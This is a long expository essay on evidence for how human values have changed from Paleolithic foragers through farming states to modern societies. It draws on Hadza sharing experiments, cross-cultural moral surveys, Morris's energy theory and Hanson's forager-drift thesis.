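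The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber have proposed that many Paleolithic people alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. On the North American Plains, military societies could punish people during the great buffalo hunts, but lost that power when the bands dispersed. Some Inuit had the opposite pattern, with fathers ruling small family groups in summer and a more communal life in the winter villages. Wengrow and Graeber suggest that rich graves such as those at Sungir belong to seasonal gatherings of this kind. If they are right, whether Paleolithic people valued equality may depend on which season we ask about.

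There is little direct evidence that Paleolithic people changed their social organization with the seasons. Animal remains can show that people used a camp only in winter, but not who gave the orders there. Singh and Glowacki report archaeological evidence that foragers in northern Australia moved between wet-season settlements and dry-season camps for at least 7,000 years, but this evidence dates from well after the Paleolithic. Even if Paleolithic people did reorganize each season, their final values need not have changed. Someone who obeyed the hunt police in autumn and mocked them in spring may have wanted both meat and independence all year.

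### The Hadza experiment

Equal shares of food don't show that anyone wanted equality. The people who have food may want others to have as much, or the people who lack it may insist on an equal share. *What explains Hadza food sharing?* reports that in earlier experiments the Hadza of northern Tanzania were less willing to share in economic games than people in complex societies, although they share food constantly in daily life. But those games only let players give, while in a Hadza camp people also get food by asking for it or taking it.

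Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) therefore let players do both in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* says that 117 Hadza adults at 11 camps took part in 2019, though *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) says there were nine.

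Each player sat in private, away from the camp, with a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of an anonymous campmate. A coin flip decided whether the player started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. The player could then give tokens to the campmate, take tokens from them or leave the split unchanged. Each token was worth a dried banana chip, a food the Hadza prize.

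Of the players who started with more, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more, which leaves about 29% who changed nothing. Of those who started with less, 58.8% took tokens. Taking two would have made the shares equal, but many took more. The most common choice across both versions was to take everything, at just over 21% of the time. The average result came close to real Hadza sharing only when players started with less and could take.

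But few players were wholly selfish. Dolan reports that players gave something away in about 31% of all decisions. If the coin split them about evenly, roughly a fifth gave even when they had started with less.

The starting position made a large difference to the final split, even though both versions had 12 tokens that the player could divide in any way. From either start, a player who wanted equality for its own sake would have ended with six each, and one who wanted only banana chips would have taken all 12. Many players seem to have objected to having less than someone else without much minding having more.

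The setting limits what one can conclude. Choices were anonymous, so campmates couldn't watch as they normally would, and banana chips from a researcher may not feel like meat that everyone saw a hunter carry in. Norms clearly matter in ordinary Hadza life. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes experiments in which Hadza put straws of honey into a common pot. How much they gave depended on the norms of the camp they were living in at the time, not on a lasting personal tendency to be generous or stingy. When researchers asked Hadza why they share food outside the household, they put reciprocity first and ranked complaints and requests very low.

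The players had also had some contact with the modern world. Those with more experience of schooling, wage work and national Swahili culture were somewhat more willing to accept having less than a campmate. Attitudes to inequality may therefore be changing even within this small population, so we can't assume that the Hadza of 2019 had the same attitudes as the Hadza of 1919, let alone as people 40,000 years ago.

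### Equality without a taste for equality

*Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) reviews societies with a reputation for equality and finds that they were often unequal in seven areas: strength and skill, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and number of children. In some of them, for instance, older or higher-status men took several wives. The paper proposes calling a society egalitarian if most people in it can secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources, regardless of the exact shares.

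By this account, equality is mostly a side effect of people looking after their own position. They demand a share of what others have, put down people who boast, build a reputation for generosity and walk away from anyone who orders them about. When everyone does this, nobody gets far ahead. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), Stibbard-Hawkes says that egalitarian societies do exist, but that people keep them that way by arguing, demanding shares and insulting those who have too much. He objects to reports that conclude from this that forager equality is a myth.

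A shared norm is harder to rule out. A demand for meat works only if the owner expects trouble for refusing, and the trouble will be worse if bystanders think the demand is fair. Smith and colleagues leave open both self-interested demands and norms of fairness that other people enforce. Playing in private removed both, so the experiment is evidence against a strong private taste for equality but cannot distinguish between the other two explanations.

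Status can also be unequal without any bullying. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026), Morgan, Watson and colleagues had 800 people play an online game in groups of ten, judging whether a picture held more blue or yellow dots. In most rounds each player also chose a group member to copy, and could see how often others had copied each person and how accurate each had been. In the researchers' model, the pull of someone who has been copied P times grows with (1 + P)^s, and they estimated s at 2.76. Someone copied three times would then attract new copiers almost seven times as strongly as someone copied once, all else equal. Influence in the groups became very unequal, though nobody could force anyone to do anything. The players were not foragers, and copying someone's judgment about dots is not much like obeying a chief, but the result suggests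 that a band could share its meat evenly and still listen mainly to two or three people.

If foragers loved equality and their descendants learned to love rank, as is often said, then values have changed enormously. But if foragers wanted food, status and freedom from bosses, later peoples may have wanted much the same things and lost the means to resist being bossed. Norms would then have changed far more than final values, which is close to what Grace suggested to Hanson. Hanson accepts much of this evidence. In *Are Humans Egalitarian?*, he argues that reducing inequality was not the main motive for practices such as sharing, and that humans have no general moral norm of equality. This fits poorly with his larger argument, because it makes foragers look more like us.

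He could still answer, as he did to Mowshowitz, that people care about their customs for their own sake. San hunters play down their own kills, and a hunter raised with that custom may have found boasting disgusting even when it threatened no one. How people divide banana chips in private doesn't show whether they have feelings like that.

### How confident one can be

High confidence:

- Paleolithic people cared about things other than survival. Ornaments and elaborate graves took far too much work for any other explanation, at least in the last 35,000 years.
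- They cared about some particular people, including children, and sometimes helped those who could not fully look after themselves.
- Many of them wanted standing among their companions and resented being dominated. Recent foragers, people in large states and the other African apes all show both tendencies.

Medium confidence:

- Many mobile bands had norms against bullying and against keeping a large kill to oneself. The main doubt is how many Paleolithic people lived in such bands.
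- Sharing depended more on demands, reciprocity and enforced norms than on a private wish for equal outcomes. The best evidence comes from a single living people.
- Norms about rank differed a good deal from place to place, and possibly from season to season.

Low confidence:

- Before about 35,000 years ago, some communities accepted inherited rank or the rule of chiefs. The food supply would have allowed it in places, but no grave or building from that time clearly shows it.
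- Most communities approved of killing outsiders, or most condemned it. Wounds can show that killings happened, and even their frequency is uncertain by a wide margin.
- People gave happiness, strangers or the suffering of animals some particular weight. Almost nothing in the ground bears on this, and recent foragers differ too much among themselves to fill the gap.

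## What recorded societies share and where they differ

Bones and campsites are weak evidence for most Paleolithic values, but written records of later societies show how widely human values can range. If nearly every recorded society holds a value, including societies whose ancestors parted deep in the Paleolithic, that value is probably old. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia around 50,000 years ago and then had little contact with the rest of the world until recent centuries. A value that Aboriginal Australians share with Koreans and Highland Scots may come from common ancestors, or it may arise wherever people live together. In either case, Paleolithic people probably had it, unless missionaries and colonial governments spread it before anthropologists arrived.

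Where recorded societies disagree, Paleolithic people's values could have been anywhere in the range. If they were within it, values can't have changed more since then than they differ between the two most dissimilar societies on record. This limit only probably holds, because comparing recorded societies would miss a value that every Paleolithic band held and every later society lost.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

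In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to predict that all societies would consider seven kinds of behavior good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions.

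The study used a standard sample of 60 societies, ranging from the Mbuti and the Copper Inuit to Koreans and Serbs. Each had at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and noted whether each one presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. Of the 962 resulting judgments, 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk treated respect for property as good.

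The result is weaker for some rules than for others, because the average society had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies, but dividing disputed resources appeared in only nine. Even if 28% of all societies thought dividing disputed resources was bad, nine societies chosen at random would all approve of it about one time in 20. For respect for property, with 54 societies, the same odds would require only about 5% of all societies to disapprove. Curry and colleagues think the gaps mostly reflect incomplete records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had evidence of more of the seven rules (correlation 0.43).

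In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They built a dictionary for each rule, with words such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and applied the dictionaries to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each rule.

| Rule | By hand, 60 societies | By computer, same 60 | By computer, all 256 |
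|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favors and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (by computer, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Among the paragraphs that people had already coded, the computer flagged 579 as being about family values, but only 110 of them were. Alfano and colleagues reply that the error is probably similar in the 196 new societies, so the true frequencies there should be close to those in the original 60. That is plausible, but a word count doesn't show whether a passage praises or condemns a behavior, so the larger study does not test whether any society thinks these behaviors are bad. In another test of such dictionaries, *Moral reckoning* (2025) reports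 that none of them captured the trends that trained readers saw in German political manifestos. Malik, Youk and colleagues have since built a successor from crowd-sourced annotations, described in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*.

Whether a society foraged, herded or farmed explained at most about 2% of the variation in how often each kind of moral word appeared in anthropologists' descriptions of it. If farming had transformed morality after the Paleolithic, we might expect a bigger difference. But the anthropologists' vocabulary may vary less than the values of the people they described.

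### How nations rank their values

Societies can approve of the same things but care about them to very different degrees. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, studied how much people care by asking them to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their own lives. They grouped the values into ten types and compared adults from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54.

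In all three groups, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) ranked first on average. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone) came next. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, stimulation and tradition were near the bottom, and power was last. A nation's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.9 with the average of the other nations' ratings.

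The main exceptions were in Africa, where the average correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black African teachers and students put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same.

Groups can also have real disagreements when their ratings are highly correlated. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Schwartz and Bardi mention pleasure as a value on which people agree little. This is a problem for anyone who, like Grace, looks for an unchanging core in happiness, though pleasure and happiness are not the same thing.

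These findings are weaker evidence about the Paleolithic than those of Curry and colleagues. Everyone in the two largest groups had spent years in school, and schools may teach similar values everywhere. People answered the questionnaire by rating abstract words on a nine-point scale, a task Schwartz and Bardi consider unsuitable for some of the world's population. The findings are good evidence that modern nations resemble one another, but the samples include no foragers.

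### Intentions and offers of money

Studies that ask about particular cases find much more disagreement. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In each story someone hit a person, took a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to do it. Listeners judged how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what it would do to his reputation.

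Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were about five times as high when an act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong Western concern with intent may come from norms that developed in the last few thousand years.

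People in the region around Yasawa often consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. A Yasawan who ignores a thief's intentions may therefore care about them but think that nobody should guess at them. The samples were also small, with only about eight people in each society judging the intentional version of a given story and about eight judging the accidental one. A finding of no effect in one society is therefore much less reliable than the finding that societies differ. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complained of "serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses" in the study.

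People in all ten societies, including Yasawa, judged a blow much less harshly if the attacker was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society was more lenient when he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

Economic games show a similar mixture. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, would offer almost nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies (*In Search of Homo Economicus*, 2001), and in none of them did people behave as this selfish model predicts. But average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera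 in Indonesia. The Hadza, who took many of their campmates' banana chips in the later experiment, made some of the lowest offers.

Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Lamalera whalers, for example, need large crews to catch a whale and have detailed rules for dividing it. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half. In those societies a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an inconvenient time, so the players may have been refusing the debt. If so, they may have cared about fairness just as much as the whalers did but treated the game as a different kind of situation.

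### The same values with different rankings and limits

Societies can agree on the seven rules and still disagree about cases, because the rules don't settle which value takes priority when two conflict, or who is owed what. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a society approved of each behavior. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and societies with opposite rankings would look the same in their data. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse.

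In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and justice, but they would have given the son opposite advice.

It matters at least as much who is owed what. One ethnographer wrote that for the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle is "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". This is consistent with the property rule as Curry and colleagues defined it, because their coding instructions described the rule as not stealing "from your group at least". Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or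 far away, or if a local authority approved of it. How far people's moral concern extends also varies between large modern societies. Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2025), in *Culture and morality*, cite research in which Chinese participants were less likely than Westerners to stand up for a victim of unfair treatment with whom they had no personal tie.

Curry and colleagues also note that societies differed in who could own what, and that some people owned other people. Two societies can therefore both respect property but disagree about whether a person can be property. All seven rules could have lasted from the Paleolithic to the present despite changes of this kind, which most people would call enormous.

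### Two readings of revenge killing

In a survey that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a victim's relatives to take revenge, and 38 of those considered it a moral duty. On one reading, these societies have different values from those that condemn revenge. According to an ethnography that Alfano and colleagues quote, an unavenged murder among the Pashtun of Pakistan stains the honor of the dead man's family. The !Kung San of the Kalahari admire healers and don't value fighting. The Pashtun seem to value something for its own sake that the !Kung don't value at all.

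On the other reading, both peoples want their families to be safe but live under different conditions. Where there are no police, a reputation for revenge can protect a family. A raider who would gain ten sheep, and who would give 200 to save his life, should stay at home if the victim's relatives have more than a 5% chance of killing him. The !Kung had no police for most of their history either, but they had no herds to guard and could usually move away from an enemy.

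The second reading is hard to refute, because conditions nearly always differ in some way. A better test is to see what the same people do when conditions change. Albania's communist government punished blood feuds and suppressed them for more than four decades. They returned after it fell in the early 1990s, when the state was weak, which supports the second reading. But some families revived quarrels from before communism, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to deter new attacks. Honor had probably become a final value for them, whatever had originally made the custom useful.

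People in feuding societies have mixed feelings about revenge. Alfano and colleagues quote a study of Montenegro in which people outside a feud badly wanted it to end but deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. These people valued both peace and honor, so a later generation that stopped feuding could have changed how it ranked the two values without gaining or losing either.

### Whether the categories are too broad

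If researchers define their categories broadly enough, they will find them everywhere. Hanson raised this problem of levels with his example of songs and music, and the study by Curry and colleagues is open to it. They counted both seeking revenge and forgiving people who apologize as reciprocity. Their list includes both bravery and deference, so it covers standing up to people as well as submitting to them. They counted a paragraph as approval even if it merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights". They concede that narrower property rules would have been less common. Their narrowest category, dividing disputed resources, was also the rarest.

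The theory can also accommodate apparent exceptions. When the Chuuk admire a thief, Curry and colleagues say, they are valuing a display of dominance above respect for property. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that India's ban on killing cows has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that Hindus may see the cow as family, as a symbol of the group or as a creature that deserves gratitude. Hindus may indeed see the cow in these ways, but if the theory allows explanations like these, few customs could count as evidence against it.

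The list may also leave out too much. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* points out that it neglects disgust, which other researchers connect with rules about purity. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another critic, notes that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. To avoid imposing modern categories, *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* builds its categories from lists of acts that traditional societies believed the gods would punish.

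But the objection does not explain everything. To check whether their ranking depended on their choice of items, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value type into two halves, 20 times over. The two halves gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.82 after adjusting for the shorter lists. A lucky choice of words is therefore unlikely to have produced the order, though this does not show that the ten types were the right ones. Barrett and colleagues also found agreement about narrow cases, such as hitting someone to reach a bucket during a fire. And even a broad category can have content. We can easily imagine a society that sees nothing good in helping relatives, but the researchers looked for one and did not find it.

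The objection matters more for some comparisons than for others. Broad categories are a poor measure of how much the values of Paleolithic foragers and modern city dwellers differ, since both would score as valuing family, loyalty and courage. They are more useful for comparing humans with other possible minds. An agent that wanted only paperclips would help its relatives or keep its promises only when that produced more paperclips, so it would differ from every society in the sample even in these broad categories.

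### Genetic change since the Paleolithic

Inferring old values from recent societies is safest if human nature has stayed much the same, but genetic change may have altered it somewhat. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people. They found strong evidence that selection had changed the frequency of gene variants at 347 places in the genome.

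The clearest examples concern disease, diet and skin color, but some of the genetic changes may have affected behavior. Most psychological traits depend on many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and researchers add these effects up into a score. In western Eurasia, scores that today predict schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell, while scores that predict years of schooling, household income and intelligence test results rose.

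Nobody went to school 9,000 years ago, so selection must have favored these variants for some other reason. They might have made people healthier or more patient, and more patience would arguably be a change in values. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past, because the scores come from people in modern industrialized societies. The same variants may have had different effects in foragers.

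A large change in a genetic score may mean only a small change in behavior. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variation in how patient people are, and its average has risen by one standard deviation. The predicted rise in patience is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The average person would then be about as patient as someone at the 59th percentile of the old population. The total genetic change could be larger, since a score includes only some of the relevant variants, or it could be zero if the variants had different effects in the past.

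The data also come from one part of the world, and only the oldest samples are from the Paleolithic, so they provide little information about people elsewhere or about the tens of thousands of years before farming. Ancient genomes cannot show whether people thought that loyalty extended beyond the band or that a murder demanded revenge. Those norms differ greatly even between neighboring peoples with similar genes, and they can change within a few generations, much too fast for genetic change to be the main cause.

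## What farming, states and religions changed

About 15,000 years ago almost everyone lived in small mobile bands. By 5,000 years ago Egypt and Mesopotamia had states, whose elites controlled the land and passed their privileges on to their children. Some foragers in southwest Asia settled in one place between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago, and the earliest farming began about 11,600 years ago (Dow and Reed 2023, *The economics of early inequality*). Mattison and DiNapoli, in *Emergence of inequality*, report almost no sustained evidence of lasting, institutional differences in wealth and power until about 12,000 years ago. The change from bands to states took some 400 generations, so hardly anyone can have noticed more than a small part of it.

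In Dow and Reed's model, inequality begins when the good land fills up. While there are few people, anyone can move to a better place, and food per person evens out across the region. As the population grows, the groups on the best land become large enough to keep strangers out. Members of each group still share equally, but everyone else has to crowd onto poorer land. Eventually the outsiders are so badly off that they will work on the good land for what they could get on the poor land, and the insiders become an elite. Better crops or weather then make these workers poorer in the long run, because the population grows and more groups close their borders, leaving only worse land open to everyone.

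Skeletons from Santa Rosa Island, off California, fit this sequence. Signs of poor health became more common there and men became shorter from about 2,200 years ago, well before chiefdoms appeared around 1,300 years ago. The islanders, like the Calusa, developed ranks without farming. Farming can also exist without much inequality. Dow and Reed cite a comparison of 21 small-scale societies in which plow farmers and herders were much more unequal than foragers, but people who gardened without plows or land markets were not.

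Differences in wealth do not show that anyone approved of them. The Stone Centre's *The mismeasure of human history* criticizes archaeological research on wealth for leaving out questions of value and mostly ignoring how owning things gave some people power over others. Written law is better evidence of what people approved of.

### What early states approved of

Under the laws of Hammurabi, king of Babylon around 1750 BCE, an upper-class man who destroyed an equal's eye lost one of his own. He paid 60 shekels of silver for a commoner's eye and half a slave's price for the slave's eye. A son who struck his father lost his hand. An adulterous wife could be drowned along with her lover, and burglars and people who sheltered runaway slaves faced death. Hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza and the Mbuti would probably not agree to any of these laws.

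The historian Ian Morris traces many such rules to inheritance. In *Farmers, Foragers, Fossils* (Morris, 2021), a set of extracts from his book on how values evolve, he points out that farmers' children needed to inherit the farm, while foragers' children needed skill and allies. Farming men therefore wanted to be sure who their children were, and they policed the sex lives of their daughters and wives far more strictly than foragers did. Peasant men tended to marry at about 30, after inheriting, and women at about 15.

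As many as one person in three in classical Athens was a slave. Morris explains slavery by a shortage of labor. Neither families nor the market could supply enough workers for harbors, roads and temples, so states and rich landowners used force. A king with some claim to be godlike stood above everyone. Morris calls the theory behind this the Old Deal and notes that it was circular, because the gods' love was supposed to explain the rulers' riches, and those riches were also taken as proof of that love.

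This evidence is limited because educated men from the elite wrote nearly all of it, while three quarters or more of the people worked the land. Modern fieldwork in farming villages helps a little. On a dig in Greece in 1982, Morris met an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. He evidently saw nothing to defend, though Morris does not report what his wife thought.

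### Morris's theory of energy and values

Morris thinks all these norms have one underlying cause, the way a society gets its energy. The figures below, from Morris (2015), *What do monkeys and humans have in common?*, cover all the energy a person uses, of which food is only about 2,000 kilocalories.

| Society | Kilocalories per person per day | Income per person per day | What fairness means |
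|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 5,000–10,000 | about $1.10 | Treating everyone the same |
| Farmers | 10,000–30,000 | $1.50–2.20 | Treating people according to rank and sex |
| Fossil-fuel users | 50,000–200,000 | $25 (world average) | Treating everyone the same |

Morris's theory has three steps. First, a society's source of energy makes some ways of organizing people work better than others. Foragers who move constantly gain little from a chief, but irrigation and large armies need someone to give orders. Second, people try various arrangements, and the societies whose arrangements work better grow, conquer their neighbors or are imitated. Third, people who live under a successful arrangement come to think it right. Morris's slogan for the result is "each age gets the thought it needs" (quoted in Pitetti 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*).

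In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris illustrated the third step with a landowner who has more fields than he can work, but whose harvest is too small to pay wages that would attract free workers. So he threatens to break his poor neighbors' legs unless they work for him. They give in, and the society's literature eventually describes the arrangement as right. Morris stressed that energy sets the advantages and disadvantages of people's choices but does not determine their values, and that people choose without knowing which choice will turn out best. He also granted that the evidence for correlation is much stronger than the evidence for causation.

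His theory is partly compatible with Grace's view. He thinks that biology gives everyone a concern for fairness, justice, love and loyalty, and that energy only affects what people take those words to mean. On his account, a Babylonian judge who set the penalty for destroying an eye by the victim's rank and a San hunter who mocked someone for boasting were both being fair as they understood it.

### Scoring the three kinds of society

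Morris sums up the three value systems in a table, which he calls "reductionist, simplifying and doubtless distorting". The version here follows a summary of his book by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A score of 0 means people think something is bad, 1 means they are in between, and 2 means they think it is good.

| Attitude to | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
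| Political hierarchy | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Economic hierarchy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gender hierarchy | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Violence | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The distance between two societies is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. Foragers and farmers differ by 2, 2, 1 and 0, so they are √9 = 3.00 apart. Farmers and fossil-fuel users are √10 = 3.16 apart, and foragers and fossil-fuel users are √3 = 1.73 apart. On these scores, modern values are much closer to foragers' values than farmers' values were.

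Farmers' attitude to violence is the hardest entry to score. IEET describes them as ambivalent, because they disapproved of private violence but accepted a good deal of state violence. Scoring them 0 instead of 1 would swap their distance from foragers with their distance from us, but would not change the distance between foragers and us.

Actual inequality followed a similar path. In Morris's figures, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (perfect inequality), averages 0.25 among foragers and 0.48 among farmers. He thinks fossil-fuel societies do best with a coefficient between 0.25 and 0.35. The summary in Stanford University's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* describes the change as a swing back towards equality, but even further away from violence.

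The scores are weaker evidence of a return than they look, because farmers have the top score for all three kinds of hierarchy, so any later change in those rows had to be downwards. Of the 81 ways to fill in a column with 0, 1 or 2, 73 are closer to the foragers than the farmers are. Even the modern distance of 1.73 is unremarkable, since 32 of the 81 columns are at least that close to the foragers.

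The result also depends on foragers having disliked hierarchy as much as Morris says. If Paleolithic people were only lukewarm about political and economic equality, as the evidence for unequal foragers might suggest, their scores would be 1 in every row, and they would be equally far (1.73) from farmers and from us.

The distances also depend on the choice of rows. In *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, Ranalli (2016) objects that Morris chose violence and hierarchy to stress the breaks between eras. Ranalli would add security and autonomy, which he thinks people have wanted throughout. Adding rows on which all three societies agree would not change the distances. But suppose we added two attitudes on which farmers still agreed with foragers and modern people have gone to the opposite extreme. The distance between foragers and us would rise to √11, or 3.32, and we would be the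 outliers. The attitude to working to a clock under a boss might be one example.

### Hanson's drift back to forager ways

Hanson explains the swing back differently. In Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future*, he argues that farming ways never became fully natural, because ten thousand years was too short for people to adapt. Religion, honor and fear of punishment had to push people into them, and such pressure works best on the poor. As industry makes people richer, they find it easier to resist this pressure and go back to what feels natural. He predicted less war and cruelty, more sexual freedom and more respect for the environment. But he expected people to keep accepting ranking and domination at school and at work, because these produce the wealth.

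He recently tried to test the idea in *Staying Like Foragers*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify each as a move towards forager style, towards farmer style or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89% were towards forager style in the century up to 2026. The figures were 59% and 65% for the two centuries before that, and 37% for 1400 to 1726.

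This fits his theory, since the West was not yet rich in the earliest period. But the same models chose the changes and judged them, and they may well have learned what "forager style" means from writers such as Hanson and Morris. The 59% figure is also not far from the 50% expected by chance. The test gives some support for a drift in the last hundred years and little for an earlier one.

Hanson and Morris agree on the direction of change but disagree about what drives it. Morris thinks equality spread because it makes industrial societies more productive. Hanson thinks selection on cultures has become weak, so people can indulge preferences that may harm their societies in the long run. He now expects our civilization to fall and be replaced by much less forager-like ones, perhaps built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim, two strict religious communities with large families. In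 *Why Modernist Value Changes?* he adds that much of the world copied the culture of whichever societies seemed to be winning. People could have adopted forager-like values this way without being drawn to them.

### Morris's critics

Morris's book includes responses from several scholars and his reply. The classicist Richard Seaford argued that ruling groups promote the ideas that suit them, and that Morris's own emphasis on competition and efficiency reflects the capitalism of his time. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, doubted that broad types and energy figures could capture what life was like in a past society. That is a fair criticism of the table, in which the peasants of Egypt and Song China get identical scores.

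The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values a society happens to hold from those it ought to hold. She suggested that when farming allowed some people to amass power and property, ideologies arose that distorted people's grasp of real moral values, and that science and widespread literacy are now helping us recover. She also doubted that values could help a society capture energy, as Morris argues they do, if the people who held them saw them only as a means to that end. For example, someone who believed that loyalty to the king was good only for the grain supply would not be very loyal.

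Morris replied that nobody could have fooled almost everyone for ten thousand years. He argued that farmers were shrewd and accepted hierarchy because they could see that it worked. He also rejected Korsgaard's distinction. He thought there were only the values biology gives us and each society's interpretations of them, with no separate set of real values.

The historical evidence does not clearly support either side. When English peasants rebelled in 1381, they declared their loyalty to the king and blamed his advisers, as Morris would expect. But one of their preachers, John Ball, asked who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun, which challenges inherited rank itself. Hammurabi's laws punished hiding runaway slaves with death, which would not have been necessary if slaves had accepted their place. People can put up with an arrangement for thousands of years because resisting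 it is dangerous.

Ranalli objects that Morris leaves out herders, who prized toughness, loyalty and honor, and who became the ruling class in much of Eurasia. Many farming societies therefore had at least two sets of values, with warriors much keener on violence and rank than the farmers below them. Ranalli also denies that farming needed slavery. Some farming societies did without it, and if an extra worker adds little to the harvest, an owner has reason to employ fewer people.

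He thinks that social organization explains values better than energy does. Athens and Venice depended on trade, which rewards initiative and needs reliable law, and this could account for their relatively modern values whatever their energy use. Today's Gulf monarchies also fit this view. Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country, yet its ruler is a hereditary emir. Morris could answer that Qatar sells fuel and never needed the complex industrial workforce that made equality advantageous elsewhere, but that would explain values by the kind of workforce a society needs rather than by how much energy it uses.

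### Gods who punish

Religion might have changed values independently of energy. In the first millennium BCE, Socrates, Confucius, the Buddha and the Hebrew prophets taught that people become good by remaking themselves, and that no godlike king could do it for them. Some of these thinkers and their successors questioned whether the poor should defer to the rich. Morris thinks the new teachings changed less than one might expect, because states took them over. The Han emperors of China rewarded Confucians who stressed duty and obedience, Rome tamed first Stoicism and then Christianity, and hierarchy was as strong afterwards as before. In the fourteenth century, a pope tried to stop Christians from saying that Jesus had been poor.

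The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others give religion a larger role. People in a band know one another, but people in a city have to deal with strangers who might cheat them. They argue that if everyone believes in a god who sees and punishes cheating, strangers can trust one another and the society can grow. In 2016 the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues reported an experiment with 591 people in eight communities. Players were supposed to divide coins according to the roll of a die, but they did it in private, so they could cheat undetected. Those who thought their god knew more and punished more gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. This supports the psychological part of the theory, but not the claim that belief in such gods came before large societies.

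In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse, Patrick Savage and colleagues tested whether gods who punish wrongdoing appeared before or after societies became large and complex. They used Seshat, a databank of historical societies, with records on 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. Such gods usually appeared afterward, which suggested that they could not have caused the growth.

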